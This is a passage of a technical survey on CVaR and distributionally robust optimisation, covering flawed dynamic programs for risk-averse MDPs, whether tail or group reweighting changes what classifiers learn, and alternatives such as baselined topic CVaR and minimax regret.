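If the slip probability is instead ten times too low at one unknown step, the expected loss rises to 5.45. Static CVaR at α = 0.10 covers that shift with a bound of 9.1, whereas nested CVaR at the same α gives 50 because it allows a slip probability of 0.5 at every step. Static CVaR therefore suits a large error in one or two places, while nested CVaR is better for a small error everywhere. Both Rigter and Chow et al. describe a compromise, under the slogan "lightning does not strike twice", in which a robust MDP limits how many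 parameters can depart from their nominal values.

Another approach replaces the adversary's hard limit with a penalty. In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) introduce a risk measure for MDPs that differs slightly from the usual step-by-step one, and prove that it is equivalent to a class of "soft" robust MDPs, which includes standard robust MDPs as a special case. For problems small enough to list every state and action, they also prove that policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps, converges to the best policy if the gradients are exact. That proof relies on a property that the usual risk measure may lack.

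One member of the class penalises the adversary by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and its risk measure is entropic risk. Decisions made in sequence cause little trouble here, because the divergence between two distributions over runs is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. Without discounting, penalising the whole run is therefore the same as penalising each step, and the planner has no remaining budget to track. For the coins with γ = 1, entropic risk is log((1 + e)/2) per toss, or about 0.62, and about 1.86 for all three tosses, whether the planner computes it for the whole run at once or step by step.

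### A dynamic program that reports too low a loss

A planner also needs an algorithm to minimise static CVaR. Ordinary dynamic programming finds the best expected loss from each state, working backwards from the last step. This method doesn't work directly for static CVaR, because the right degree of caution later in a run depends on what has happened earlier.

A decomposition due to Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler keeps track of this. For a fixed policy, and leaving out the loss at the current step,

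CVaR_y(x) = max over ξ of Σ P(x′ | x) ξ(x′) CVaR_{yξ(x′)}(x′),

where CVaR_y(x) is the CVaR at level y of the loss still to come from state x. The factors ξ(x′) lie between 0 and 1/y, and the altered probabilities add up to 1. If the adversary makes a transition more probable, the level rises and less of the budget remains. If the adversary makes it less probable, the level falls.

In the coin example, the planner starts at level 0.5. The adversary raises the probability of a first head from 0.5 to 0.75, a factor of 1.5, so the level after a head is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The CVaR of the next two tosses at that level is 4/3, and adding the first head gives 7/3. The probability of a first tail falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a factor of 0.5, so the level after a tail is 0.25, where the CVaR of the next two tosses is 2. The average under the adversary's probabilities is 0.75 × 7/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.25, as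 before.

Chow and colleagues turned this decomposition into a method for finding the best policy. They added the level y to the state and let the planner choose an action for each combination of the two. Leaving out discounting, their equation is

V(x, y) = min over a { loss(x, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) }.

They claimed that the solution gives the lowest CVaR from every state and at every α at once. Many later papers adopted the method, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues then showed that the method can give the wrong answer however finely the computer divides the range of α levels.

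Their counterexample has a single decision. Half of all runs start in state 1, where the planner can gamble or play safe. The gamble loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6, while playing safe yields 0. The other half start in state 2, where the planner always gains 10. The level is α = 0.5.

If the planner gambles, the worst half of outcomes consists of the loss of 50, with probability 0.2, and gains of 10, with probability 0.3. CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 14. If it plays safe, the worst half consists entirely of state 1 and CVaR is 0. The true optimum is 0, but the dynamic program returns −4, a gain of 4.

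To see why, let q be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1. The level at state 1 is then also q, and each action's value changes with q.

| q | Gamble | Play safe | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1.0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Highest over all q | 14 | 0 | −4 |

An actual policy must choose an action in state 1 before the adversary chooses the worst case. The planner therefore finds the highest value in each action's column and picks the action with the lower one, which gives 0. The dynamic program first takes the lower value in each row and then the highest of those. In effect, it lets the planner gamble if the adversary makes q large and play safe if q is small. The dynamic program swaps the order of the minimum over actions and the maximum over altered models, which can change the answer.

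The loss that the program reports is either correct or too low, because a maximum of minima can never exceed the corresponding minimum of maxima. Underestimating the loss is dangerous because a designer may treat the reported number as a worst-case bound. The policy can be wrong too. At q = 0.6 the two actions tie, so the program may return the gamble, whose true CVaR is 14. The second proposition of Rigter and colleagues has the same fault, because the planner in their game observes the remaining budget and can respond to the adversary's earlier moves.

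Godbout and Durand explain the failure by looking at how the program evaluates a single policy. A policy that depends on the level has two values. One is the program's, and the other is the true static CVaR of the actions that the robot takes when it follows the policy from level α. They prove that the two agree exactly when some worst reweighting of whole runs is compatible with an assignment of levels to histories that meets three conditions:

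- The level starts at α and, at the end of each run, equals α times that run's likelihood ratio.
- At each step, the implied altered transition probabilities add up to 1.
- At each assigned level, the policy's rule prescribes the action that the robot actually takes.

The counterexample shows how the conditions can conflict. The rule is to gamble in state 1 if the level is above 0.6 and otherwise play safe. The program's solution has q = 0.6, so the robot plays safe. If the robot plays safe, the true worst case puts all the probability on state 1, which makes the level there 1. But at level 1 the rule is to gamble. No assignment meets all three conditions, and the program returns −4 for a policy whose true CVaR is 0.

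The decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy that ignores the level, because the third condition then can't conflict with the others. There is also no minimum over actions to exchange with the maximum, so searching for the worst reweighting step by step gives the same answer as searching over whole runs.

Godbout and Durand also show that even a better algorithm could not find one policy that is optimal for every α. In a related example with three actions, the best action in one state differs between α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But the robot reaches that state at level 0.5 in all three cases, so a rule based only on the state and the level cannot choose the best action for all three values of α. They recommend training a separate policy for each α of interest.

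Methods that track the running loss already work this way, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their result doesn't affect them. These methods start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with the threshold w:

min over policies of min over w of { w + E[(Z − w)⁺] / α }.

Both operations are minimisations, so their order doesn't matter. For each w, the planner solves an ordinary expected-loss problem in which the state includes the loss so far, then searches over w. In the counterexample, w = −10 is an optimal threshold for both actions and gives 14 for the gamble and 0 for playing safe. The drawback is the computation required, because the running loss can take far more values than a level between 0 and 1, and the search must be repeated for each α.

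The same reasoning explains why Hau and colleagues could find a correct dynamic program for VaR. Splitting VaR across states involves no adversary, so the planner chooses both the levels and the actions to reduce the loss. EVaR does worse than CVaR, since a published decomposition of it fails even when only one action is available. Hau and colleagues derive a correct decomposition for evaluating a fixed policy, but it has the same problem as CVaR's when the planner uses it to choose actions.

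The dual theorem for whole runs still applies to any policy whose static CVaR the planner computes correctly, but it doesn't guarantee the value that the flawed program reports.

### Robots on altered maps

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle crossing a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run. Discounting limits the total cost of all other moves to 20. On the original map, a smaller α led to slightly longer routes and fewer collisions.

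They then computed two policies on the original map, one at α = 1, which minimises the mean, and one at α = 0.11. To simulate errors in the map, they moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. They made 20 altered maps and ran each policy 20 times on every map.

| Policy | Failures in 400 runs | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | over 120 | 18.137 |
| α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

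The cautious policy's successful runs had only 4% higher cost, but discounting hides some of the difference, and its routes were probably about a fifth longer. The 400 runs are not fully independent, because a policy whose route is blocked on one map will probably fail on most of its 20 runs there. The 120 failures could therefore come from as few as seven maps. The difference in failures is still large, and it doesn't depend on whether the flawed dynamic program found the true optimum, because Chow and colleagues counted failures directly.

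They present the result as evidence of robustness to modelling errors, but Proposition 1 doesn't predict it, even in its repaired form. The proposition covers changes in transition probabilities, with the loss of each run held fixed. Moving an obstacle doesn't change how the vehicle moves. It changes the loss in two cells, raising it from 1 to 40 in the obstacle's new cell and making the old cell safe. One could instead model a collision as a transition to a final "crashed" state, but a crash in an empty cell is outside the original map's support, so the proposition doesn't cover that change either.

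Safety margins are a more likely explanation. A vehicle next to an obstacle slips into it with probability 0.05 × 1/4 = 0.0125 per move, if all four neighbouring cells are equally likely. A policy that minimises the mean will take that risk to save a few moves. At α = 0.11 the same risk counts up to nine times as much, and about nine such moves fill almost the whole tail with crashes. This strongly favours routes that leave an empty cell between the vehicle and each obstacle.

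With that empty cell, a single slip can't cause a crash, and an obstacle that moves by one cell can't land on the route. Without it, an obstacle beside the route has about a 1 in 8 chance of landing on the route. A route that passes three such obstacles would be blocked on about a third of maps, which is close to the observed failure rate of the policy that minimises the mean.

If this explanation is right, the protection comes from the noise in the nominal model and lasts only while the map errors are about as large as the slips. Without slips, the loss on any fixed route would be known in advance, so the CVaR of that loss would equal its mean at every α. Both planners would then choose the shortest route and fail equally often on the altered maps. If obstacles moved by three cells, a one-cell margin would help much less. Chow and colleagues report neither test. They also report no comparison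 with a planner that minimises the mean on a map with enlarged obstacles, which might have done as well as CVaR.

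## Does minimising the tail change what a classifier learns?

Lowering α usually changes a planner's route, but a hospital that trains a classifier on CVaR may get the same classifier it would have got with ERM. The CVaR bound still holds in that case, but it is no reason to train on CVaR instead of ERM. Whether the classifiers differ depends largely on how the loss scores errors and whether the model can fit every training example.

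### When every error costs the same

The usual score for a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate. If the error rate is below α, the worst share α of patients contains every misdiagnosed patient and some whose diagnosis is correct. If the error rate is α or more, the worst share consists entirely of errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, express this as

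CVaR = min{1, error rate / α}.

At α = 0.10, error rates of 4% and 6% give CVaRs of 0.4 and 0.6, while 12% and 30% both give 1. A lower error rate never means a higher CVaR, so a classifier with the lowest error rate in the available family also has the lowest CVaR. If that error rate is below α, the same classifiers minimise both error rate and CVaR. Above α, CVaR is always 1, so minimising CVaR does not favour an error rate of 12% over one of 30%. Choosing a smaller α, which is more cautious, widens the range of error rates where this happens. At α = 0.01, every classifier that errs on more than 1% of patients has a CVaR of 1.

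CVaR also does not depend on who bears the errors. Suppose one classifier misdiagnoses 6% of patients at every clinic. Another is always wrong at a clinic that treats 5% of the patients and always right elsewhere. At α = 0.10, CVaR is 0.6 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so minimising CVaR selects the second.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, which they first posted in 2016, prove a similar result for uncertainty sets based on f-divergences. Let R be a classifier's error rate under the nominal model, and let R_adv be its highest error rate over all distributions within a chosen divergence of that model. Their Theorem 1 states that for any two classifiers θ₁ and θ₂ with R_adv(θ₁) < 1,

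R_adv(θ₁) < R_adv(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).

If R_adv(θ₁) is 1, R_adv is also 1 for every classifier with an equal or higher error rate. The theorem assumes that the loss is 0 or 1 and that the adversary may reweight each example separately, subject only to the limit on the divergence. It holds for any family of classifiers, and for a finite sample as well as a population. Because all errors have the same loss, the worst distribution can give them all the same likelihood ratio, so R_adv depends only on the error rate.

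| Error rate | CVaR at α = 0.10 | Worst error rate in a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4 | about 35% |
| 6% | 0.6 | about 40% |
| 12% | 1 | about 53% |
| 30% | 1 | about 78% |

The worst-case error over a Kullback-Leibler ball still differs between classifiers with error rates of 12% and 30%, but both measures rank classifiers by error rate alone. Hu and colleagues conclude that a designer who uses the worst-case error to choose a setting, such as the strength of a regularisation penalty, will choose the setting that gives the lowest ordinary error.

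### Smooth training losses

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise directly because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, which also depends on how confident the classifier is. The CVaR of this loss is not a function of the error rate, so tail training could in principle give a different classifier.

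Suppose all patients look the same to the classifier and 20% of them are ill. ERM with the logistic loss predicts a 20% chance of illness. CVaR at α = 0.5 allows the share of ill patients to double, so tail training predicts 40%, and the diagnosis is still "healthy". At α = 0.4 the adversary can make the two groups equal in size, and the prediction becomes 50%. It stays there for every smaller α, so the classifier no longer favours "healthy" but never favours "ill".

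Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth divergences. They assume that the designer knows the true training distribution, can choose any function as a classifier, and uses one of a broad class of standard losses that includes the logistic loss. Under these assumptions, every solution of the worst-case problem makes the same predictions as the classifier with the lowest error on the training distribution, except possibly on inputs that have zero probability under the worst-case distribution. At least one solution makes the same predictions as that classifier on all inputs.

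Another of their theorems covers finite data and any differentiable model with a single numerical output. Any stationary point of worst-case training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, whose slope is the original slope times a factor that grows with the original loss. For CVaR, the factor is zero below the threshold w and 1/α above it, so the steeper loss is the excess loss (ℓ − w)⁺/α from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

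Hu and colleagues argue that training with the steeper loss still targets the lowest error on the training distribution, provided examples on the decision boundary keep some weight. This condition can fail with CVaR. The logistic loss at the boundary is log 2, or about 0.69. If the classifier gets more than a share α of examples wrong, the threshold w rises above 0.69 and the examples near the boundary no longer affect training. Even where the argument holds, the two classifiers may differ, because a model too simple to reach the lowest possible error may learn a different boundary under a different loss.

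### Reweighting known groups

Hu and colleagues blame the result partly on the freedom of the adversary, which can simply put more weight on whichever examples have the highest loss. Their remedy is to reweight whole groups. The designer sorts the training data by class, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection, and assumes that only the proportions of these groups will change. For the chi-square divergence (here without the factor of one half) and a radius δ that is not too large, the worst-case error is

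R + √δ × (standard deviation of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size).

With δ = 0.5, the classifier from the clinic example that errs on 6% of patients at every clinic has a worst-case error of 6%, because its error rate does not vary. The other classifier's error rate has a standard deviation of about 0.22 across clinics, and its worst-case error is about 20%. This ranking is the reverse of the one CVaR gave.

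Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5. The worst-case errors below allow the class proportions to shift.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting single examples | Reweighting classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letter | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Satimage | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |

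Reweighting classes reduced the worst-case error on all of the eight datasets except Satimage, but it usually raised the ordinary error, for example from 15.3% to 18.7% on Adult. Reweighting individual examples gave a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets. By Theorem 1, its worst-case error over its own uncertainty set was therefore no lower than ERM's, although it reached the lowest worst-case value of the smooth loss. Hu and colleagues suspect that reweighting individual examples was too sensitive to outliers.

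### Choosing a classifier at random

Zhai and colleagues keep the uncertainty set and the 0-1 loss but allow the classifier to be random. In their example, five classifiers each have an error rate of 10%, and no two make the same mistake. Used alone, each has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.10. If the system picks one at random for each patient, half the patients have a 20% chance of an error and the rest have none. The average error is still 10%, but CVaR falls to 0.2. Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

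A deterministic system can do better than the example suggests. A majority vote of the five classifiers would be right for every patient, because at most one classifier is wrong about any given patient. Randomisation is more useful when the classifiers share too many mistakes for voting to correct.

To build a suitable collection, Zhai and colleagues adapt boosting, a method that trains classifiers one after another:

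1. Train a classifier with equal weight on every example.
2. Find the example weights under which even the best classifier so far has the highest error. No weight may exceed 1/α times its original value, as in the dual theorem.
3. Train a new classifier on those weights, and repeat.
4. Solve a linear program on validation data for the selection probabilities that minimise CVaR.

If the training procedure can always produce a classifier with a weighted error of at most g, a version of the method brings the training CVaR within δ of g after at most about (32/δ²) log(1/α) classifiers. For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.1, that is about 7,400. The experiments used 50 or 100 classifiers, on a table of criminal records and three image datasets. In the plotted results, the ensemble's CVaR was much lower than ERM's at small α. At large α, the linear program put nearly all the probability on the first classifier,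 which came from ERM.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles improve the tail by lowering accuracy for the majority. They add that people could exploit the randomness. For example, a rejected credit-card applicant could keep applying until the system picks a more favourable classifier. The bound also applies only to shifts that don't depend on the random choice. Once the system has picked a classifier, that classifier's errors are fixed, and its error rate would be 100% on a population made up only of people it misclassifies.

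### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks raise a separate problem, because many of them can fit all their training data. If every training loss is zero, the mean, the CVaR at every α and the average loss of every group are also zero, so the network minimises all these objectives at once. But many networks can fit the same data and behave differently on new cases. Tail training might still help if it led to a network that does better on those cases.

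Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that in some models it leads to the same one. They consider every method that repeatedly reweights the examples and then takes a training step, which includes CVaR training and most forms of DRO. For a linear model with parameters θ and squared loss, one step is

θ ← θ − η Σ qᵢ (⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

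where qᵢ is the current weight on example i, ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ is the prediction and η is the step size. Whatever the weights, the step adds some combination of the training inputs xᵢ to θ. If there are more parameters than examples and no input is a combination of the others, exactly one such combination, added to the starting point, fits all the examples. Any reweighting method that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at the same θ as ERM.

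In a demonstration, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed weights that balance the two digits, and a method that minimises the worst group's loss all converged to the same parameters, even with a weak penalty on parameter size. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, the methods converged to different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

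They extend the result to very wide neural networks, where the difference between the predictions of reweighting and ERM shrinks to zero as the width grows. This extension assumes that every example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR doesn't clearly meet that condition, because at each step it gives zero weight to most examples.

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so a linear classifier's parameters keep growing and only their direction matters. Under similar assumptions, the direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier regardless of the example weights. This classifier keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the boundary.

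For regression, if a wide network trained with a penalty reaches a training loss below a small ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most order √ε. For the weights to change the predictions much, the designer therefore has to accept a noticeably worse fit to the training data.

These proofs cover only linear and extremely wide networks trained without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons from 2021 in which reweighting rarely beat ERM on real data, even with early stopping, and *Contextures* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies. Zhai and colleagues suggest starting from a better pretrained network, collecting more data, or changing the loss so that smaller groups get wider margins.

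### Group DRO and regularisation

The experiments in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) already showed the effect of the fit. The paper's method, group DRO, minimises the highest average loss among known groups. In one of its datasets, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can rely on the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In another, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

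The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard regularisation, ERM and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues describe their worst-group results as similar, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds, where group DRO was already 17 points ahead. A strong penalty prevented a perfect fit, so each method got some training examples wrong, and which ones depended on its objective. On Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on the worst group of training images fell to 35.7%, whereas group DRO's stayed at 97.5%.

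Because regularisation made ERM worse, comparing the methods row by row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. With each method at its best setting, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 26 points higher on Waterbirds and 47 points higher on CelebA, while its average accuracy is 3 or 4 points lower. These gains are still large, but they depend on group labels. Without labels, CVaR would need an α of about 0.012 to cover a group of 56 images, and it would then have to cover every other set of 56 images as well.

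### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks show a similar gap between tail training on single examples and training on groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) compare many methods on five tabular datasets, including data on census incomes and bank customers. They pair each attribute with the label to define four groups, then measure accuracy on the group where it is lowest. A classifier would have this accuracy if the population shifted entirely to that group.

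| Training method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 44.67% |
| CVaR | 45.62% |
| DRO with a Kullback-Leibler ball | 43.22% |
| DRO with a chi-square ball | 47.82% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 71.79% |

CVaR gained about 1 point over ERM, while group DRO gained 27. CVaR's gain is small next to the effect of other choices. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), a stronger network trained by ERM beat the standard ERM baseline by more than 5 points of worst-group accuracy on six of nine datasets. On one of the six, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.6%.

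Group DRO can also work with estimated groups. Kim and colleagues take TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, and fine-tune 0.016% of its parameters. They form groups by clustering similar records within each class. On the five datasets, worst-group accuracy was 47.34% after fine-tuning with ERM and 72.57% after fine-tuning with group DRO on the estimated groups. Some of this gain probably comes from the class labels, since clustering within classes lets the method give more weight to the rarer class.

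Kim and colleagues also test a geographical shift by training on incomes in one US state and testing in another. Averaged over three transfers, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.17% for the original TabPFN to 68.32% with estimated groups. But it fell from 71.86% to 66.43% when the training data came from Massachusetts and the test data from Michigan. So even the choice of estimated groups can protect against the wrong shift.

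*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports a more extreme case on the Adult data, with a deliberate shift between the training and test data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for standard DRO and 56% for group DRO. Standard DRO's worst-group accuracy stayed near zero at every setting of its robustness parameter.

Methods that use known groups also have limits, because the composition of a group can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) alters the composition of the minority group in Waterbirds and CelebA. Most existing methods then lose worst-group accuracy, and the accuracy of one strong competing method falls by about 34.7% on CelebA.

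### Where the objectives differ

Defenders of tail training can reply that the strictest results depend on a 0-1 loss or a perfect fit, and many problems have neither. In regression, the loss grows with the size of the error, and designers usually train and test with the same loss. Hu and colleagues accept that worst-case training can then provide real robustness, though it may be very sensitive to outliers. Duchi and Namkoong's example of scattered groups, which uses a squared loss, is one such case.

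A classifier can have graded losses too. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 100 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. One classifier misses a cancer in 1% of patients and raises a false alarm in 30%. Another misses a cancer in 1.2% and raises a false alarm in 5%.

| Classifier | Mean loss | CVaR at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% missed, 30% false alarms | 1.30 | 10.9 |
| 1.2% missed, 5% false alarms | 1.25 | 12.5 |

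ERM selects the second classifier and CVaR selects the first. But the two objectives don't always disagree when losses are graded. If no more than a share α of patients have any loss, CVaR is the mean loss divided by α, as it is for the second classifier. If both classifiers met that condition, CVaR and the mean would rank them in the same order.

A model with limited capacity can't fit every example, so the weights affect which ones it gets wrong. This is why Group DRO needed strong regularisation. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) measures the effect of reweighting on six types of classifier. The changes were largest in logistic regression and a basic neural network, and smaller in tree-based models. When two groups differed in their share of positive cases, reweighting nearly always reduced missed positives in the group with the lower share and increased them in the other. Overall accuracy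 changed by less than 0.1 points. With a decision tree, reweighting turned almost equal rates of missed positives into a gap of 4.3 points.

A designer can also restore some of this effect in a large network by retraining only the last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives weights for this setting and finds that the best weights depend on the effective dimension of the network's features, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. It estimates that dimension with a rule of thumb.

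In Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment, robust training of the final stage reduced errors on the rarer typewritten digits, which is good evidence that the difference can be useful. The result is consistent with Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues, under which the worst-case error over all reweightings can't fall unless overall error also falls, but the error on a particular group can.

Even when DRO changes the decision, the new one may not suit the shift that occurs. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) simulates a newsvendor who stocks two products and loses more from running out of the second. With DRO, the newsvendor orders more of the second product as the uncertainty set grows. Across 500 simulated directions of shift, this tended to help when demand for the second product rose. When demand rose mainly for the first, a small set could still slightly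 improve on ERM, but losses grew as the set became much too large.

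## Are the worst losses the ones that matter after a shift?

CVaR gives weight to the cases that have a high loss now. This helps after a shift only if those cases become more common or errors on them matter more. A high loss is weak evidence of either, because it may only mean that the outcome is hard to predict, and then extra weight in training achieves little.

### Removable loss and noise

A group's average loss has two parts. One is irreducible noise, the lowest average loss any available model could reach on that group. The rest is removable, because a model better suited to the group would not incur it. CVaR depends only on their sum.

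Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how many days each patient will stay. Half the patients belong to a steady group that always stays 10 days. The other half belong to a variable group that stays 9 or 19 days with equal probability, or 14 on average. The model can't tell the groups apart, so it predicts the same number for everyone. The loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss, steady group | Loss, variable group | Mean loss | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
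|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 4 | 29 (25 noise, 4 removable) | 16.5 | 29 |
| 14 days | 16 | 25 (all noise) | 20.5 | 25 |

ERM selects 12 days and CVaR selects 14. The variable group makes up the worst half of losses under both predictions, so CVaR reduces that group's removable loss from 4 to 0 and raises the steady group's from 4 to 16. If the hospital later serves only variable patients, the average loss is 4 lower with the CVaR prediction than with ERM's, but if it serves only steady patients, the average loss is 12 higher. The CVaR prediction has the lower average loss only when the variable group exceeds three-quarters of all patients. The bound of 25 holds for any mix of the two groups, but it consists entirely of noise in the variable group, which the hospital may see less often.

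### Users who leave

High loss can itself cause a shift, because people may stop using a system that serves them badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study systems that a company retrains on data from its remaining users. If a speech recogniser makes more errors on a minority accent, speakers with that accent leave, and the next training set contains fewer of them. The expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next according to

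next λₖ = λₖ ν(Rₖ) + bₖ,

where λₖ is the current number, Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share who stay at that loss and bₖ is the number of new users.

In one of their examples, two equal groups have the values −1 and 1. The system predicts a single number with squared loss, and the share of users who stay is e raised to minus the loss. A prediction of 0 gives both groups the same loss, but ERM doesn't remain there. If one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves towards it and more of its members stay. A small imbalance grows by about 10% per round.

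Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball instead of using ERM. The ball contains every group above a chosen size, so they need no group labels. For a group with a 20% share, their radius is 16, although 4 would be enough to include it. They prove that if minimizing this worst-case loss keeps every group's loss low enough in each round, no group shrinks below the chosen size.

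They first simulated two groups that each gained 1,000 new users per round and lost users in proportion to the error rate. One linear classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for one group was right half the time on the other. Under ERM, accuracy on the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under the robust method, it stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% when that group made up 1% of users.

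In the second experiment, on text autocompletion, Hashimoto and colleagues trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 366,361 tweets with five mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. They paid people to retype tweets in one of the two dialects using these models, and collected 1,000 responses. From these responses they simulated how the user population would change. The robust method raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. The participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and no real users quit.

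In these experiments the high-loss group becomes rarer, which is the opposite of the shift in CVaR's worst case. The designer gives this group weight because they want to keep its users. Hashimoto and colleagues defend this aim with the philosopher John Rawls's principle of maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. They consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

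### Topics with a baseline

The worst individual examples may not represent future data. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) trained language models on mixtures of Yelp reviews and newswire sentences, then tested them on reviews alone. It measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally plausible words at each point in a text, so lower is better. A model trained on 500,000 review sentences had a perplexity of 32. Adding nine times as many news sentences raised it to 43.

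CVaR over individual sentences at α = 0.2 was much worse, with a perplexity above 80 for every mixture. Its worst fifth could consist entirely of garbled sentences that match no real test set. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics with a clustering algorithm and took CVaR over topics, leaving the mix of sentences within each topic fixed. They also subtracted a baseline from each topic's loss:

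max over q of Σ q_z (L_z − H_z), with q_z ≤ p_z/α.

Here p_z is the topic's share of the training data, q_z is its altered share, L_z is the model's average loss on the topic and H_z is an estimate of the lowest possible loss, made with a bigram model for each topic. A bigram model is far from the best possible, but an error in H_z that is the same for every topic doesn't change which model is best.

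In the hospital example, the baselines are 0 and 25. After subtracting them, both groups have a loss of 4 at a prediction of 12 days, and 12 days becomes the best prediction. In the language experiment, training without the baseline focused almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews, and the resulting model did poorly on reviews.

When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half the increase caused by adding news. The guarantee doesn't cover this result, because the test raised the share of reviews tenfold and the α used in training allowed no topic's share to rise more than fivefold. Oren and colleagues kept α at 0.2 for small shares because lower values made training unstable. The method also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. A poor choice of α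 raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points.

### Regret instead of loss

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, build a subtraction of this kind into a general objective. The regret of a model f under a distribution P is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the available family achieves under P:

Regret_P(f) = R_P(f) − min over g of R_P(g).

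Minimax regret optimisation replaces the expected loss in DRO with regret. Agarwal and Zhang give an example of estimating a mean with squared loss, where the only possible estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. The value is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second.

| Estimate | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
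|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6, which saves 0.03 on the noisy distribution and gives up 0.21 on the other. Minimax regret selects 0.3.

Minimizing the worst regret can also lead to a worse choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models and two distributions. They leave one value in the example open. With that value filled in, the losses on the two distributions are 0 and 1 for the first model, 0.5 and 0.9 for the second, and 0.51 and 0.4 for the third. The worst regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second model, although the third is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. This happens because regret on the first distribution is measured against the first model's zero loss, which neither of the others can approach. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting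 could produce such an unmatchable loss in practice.

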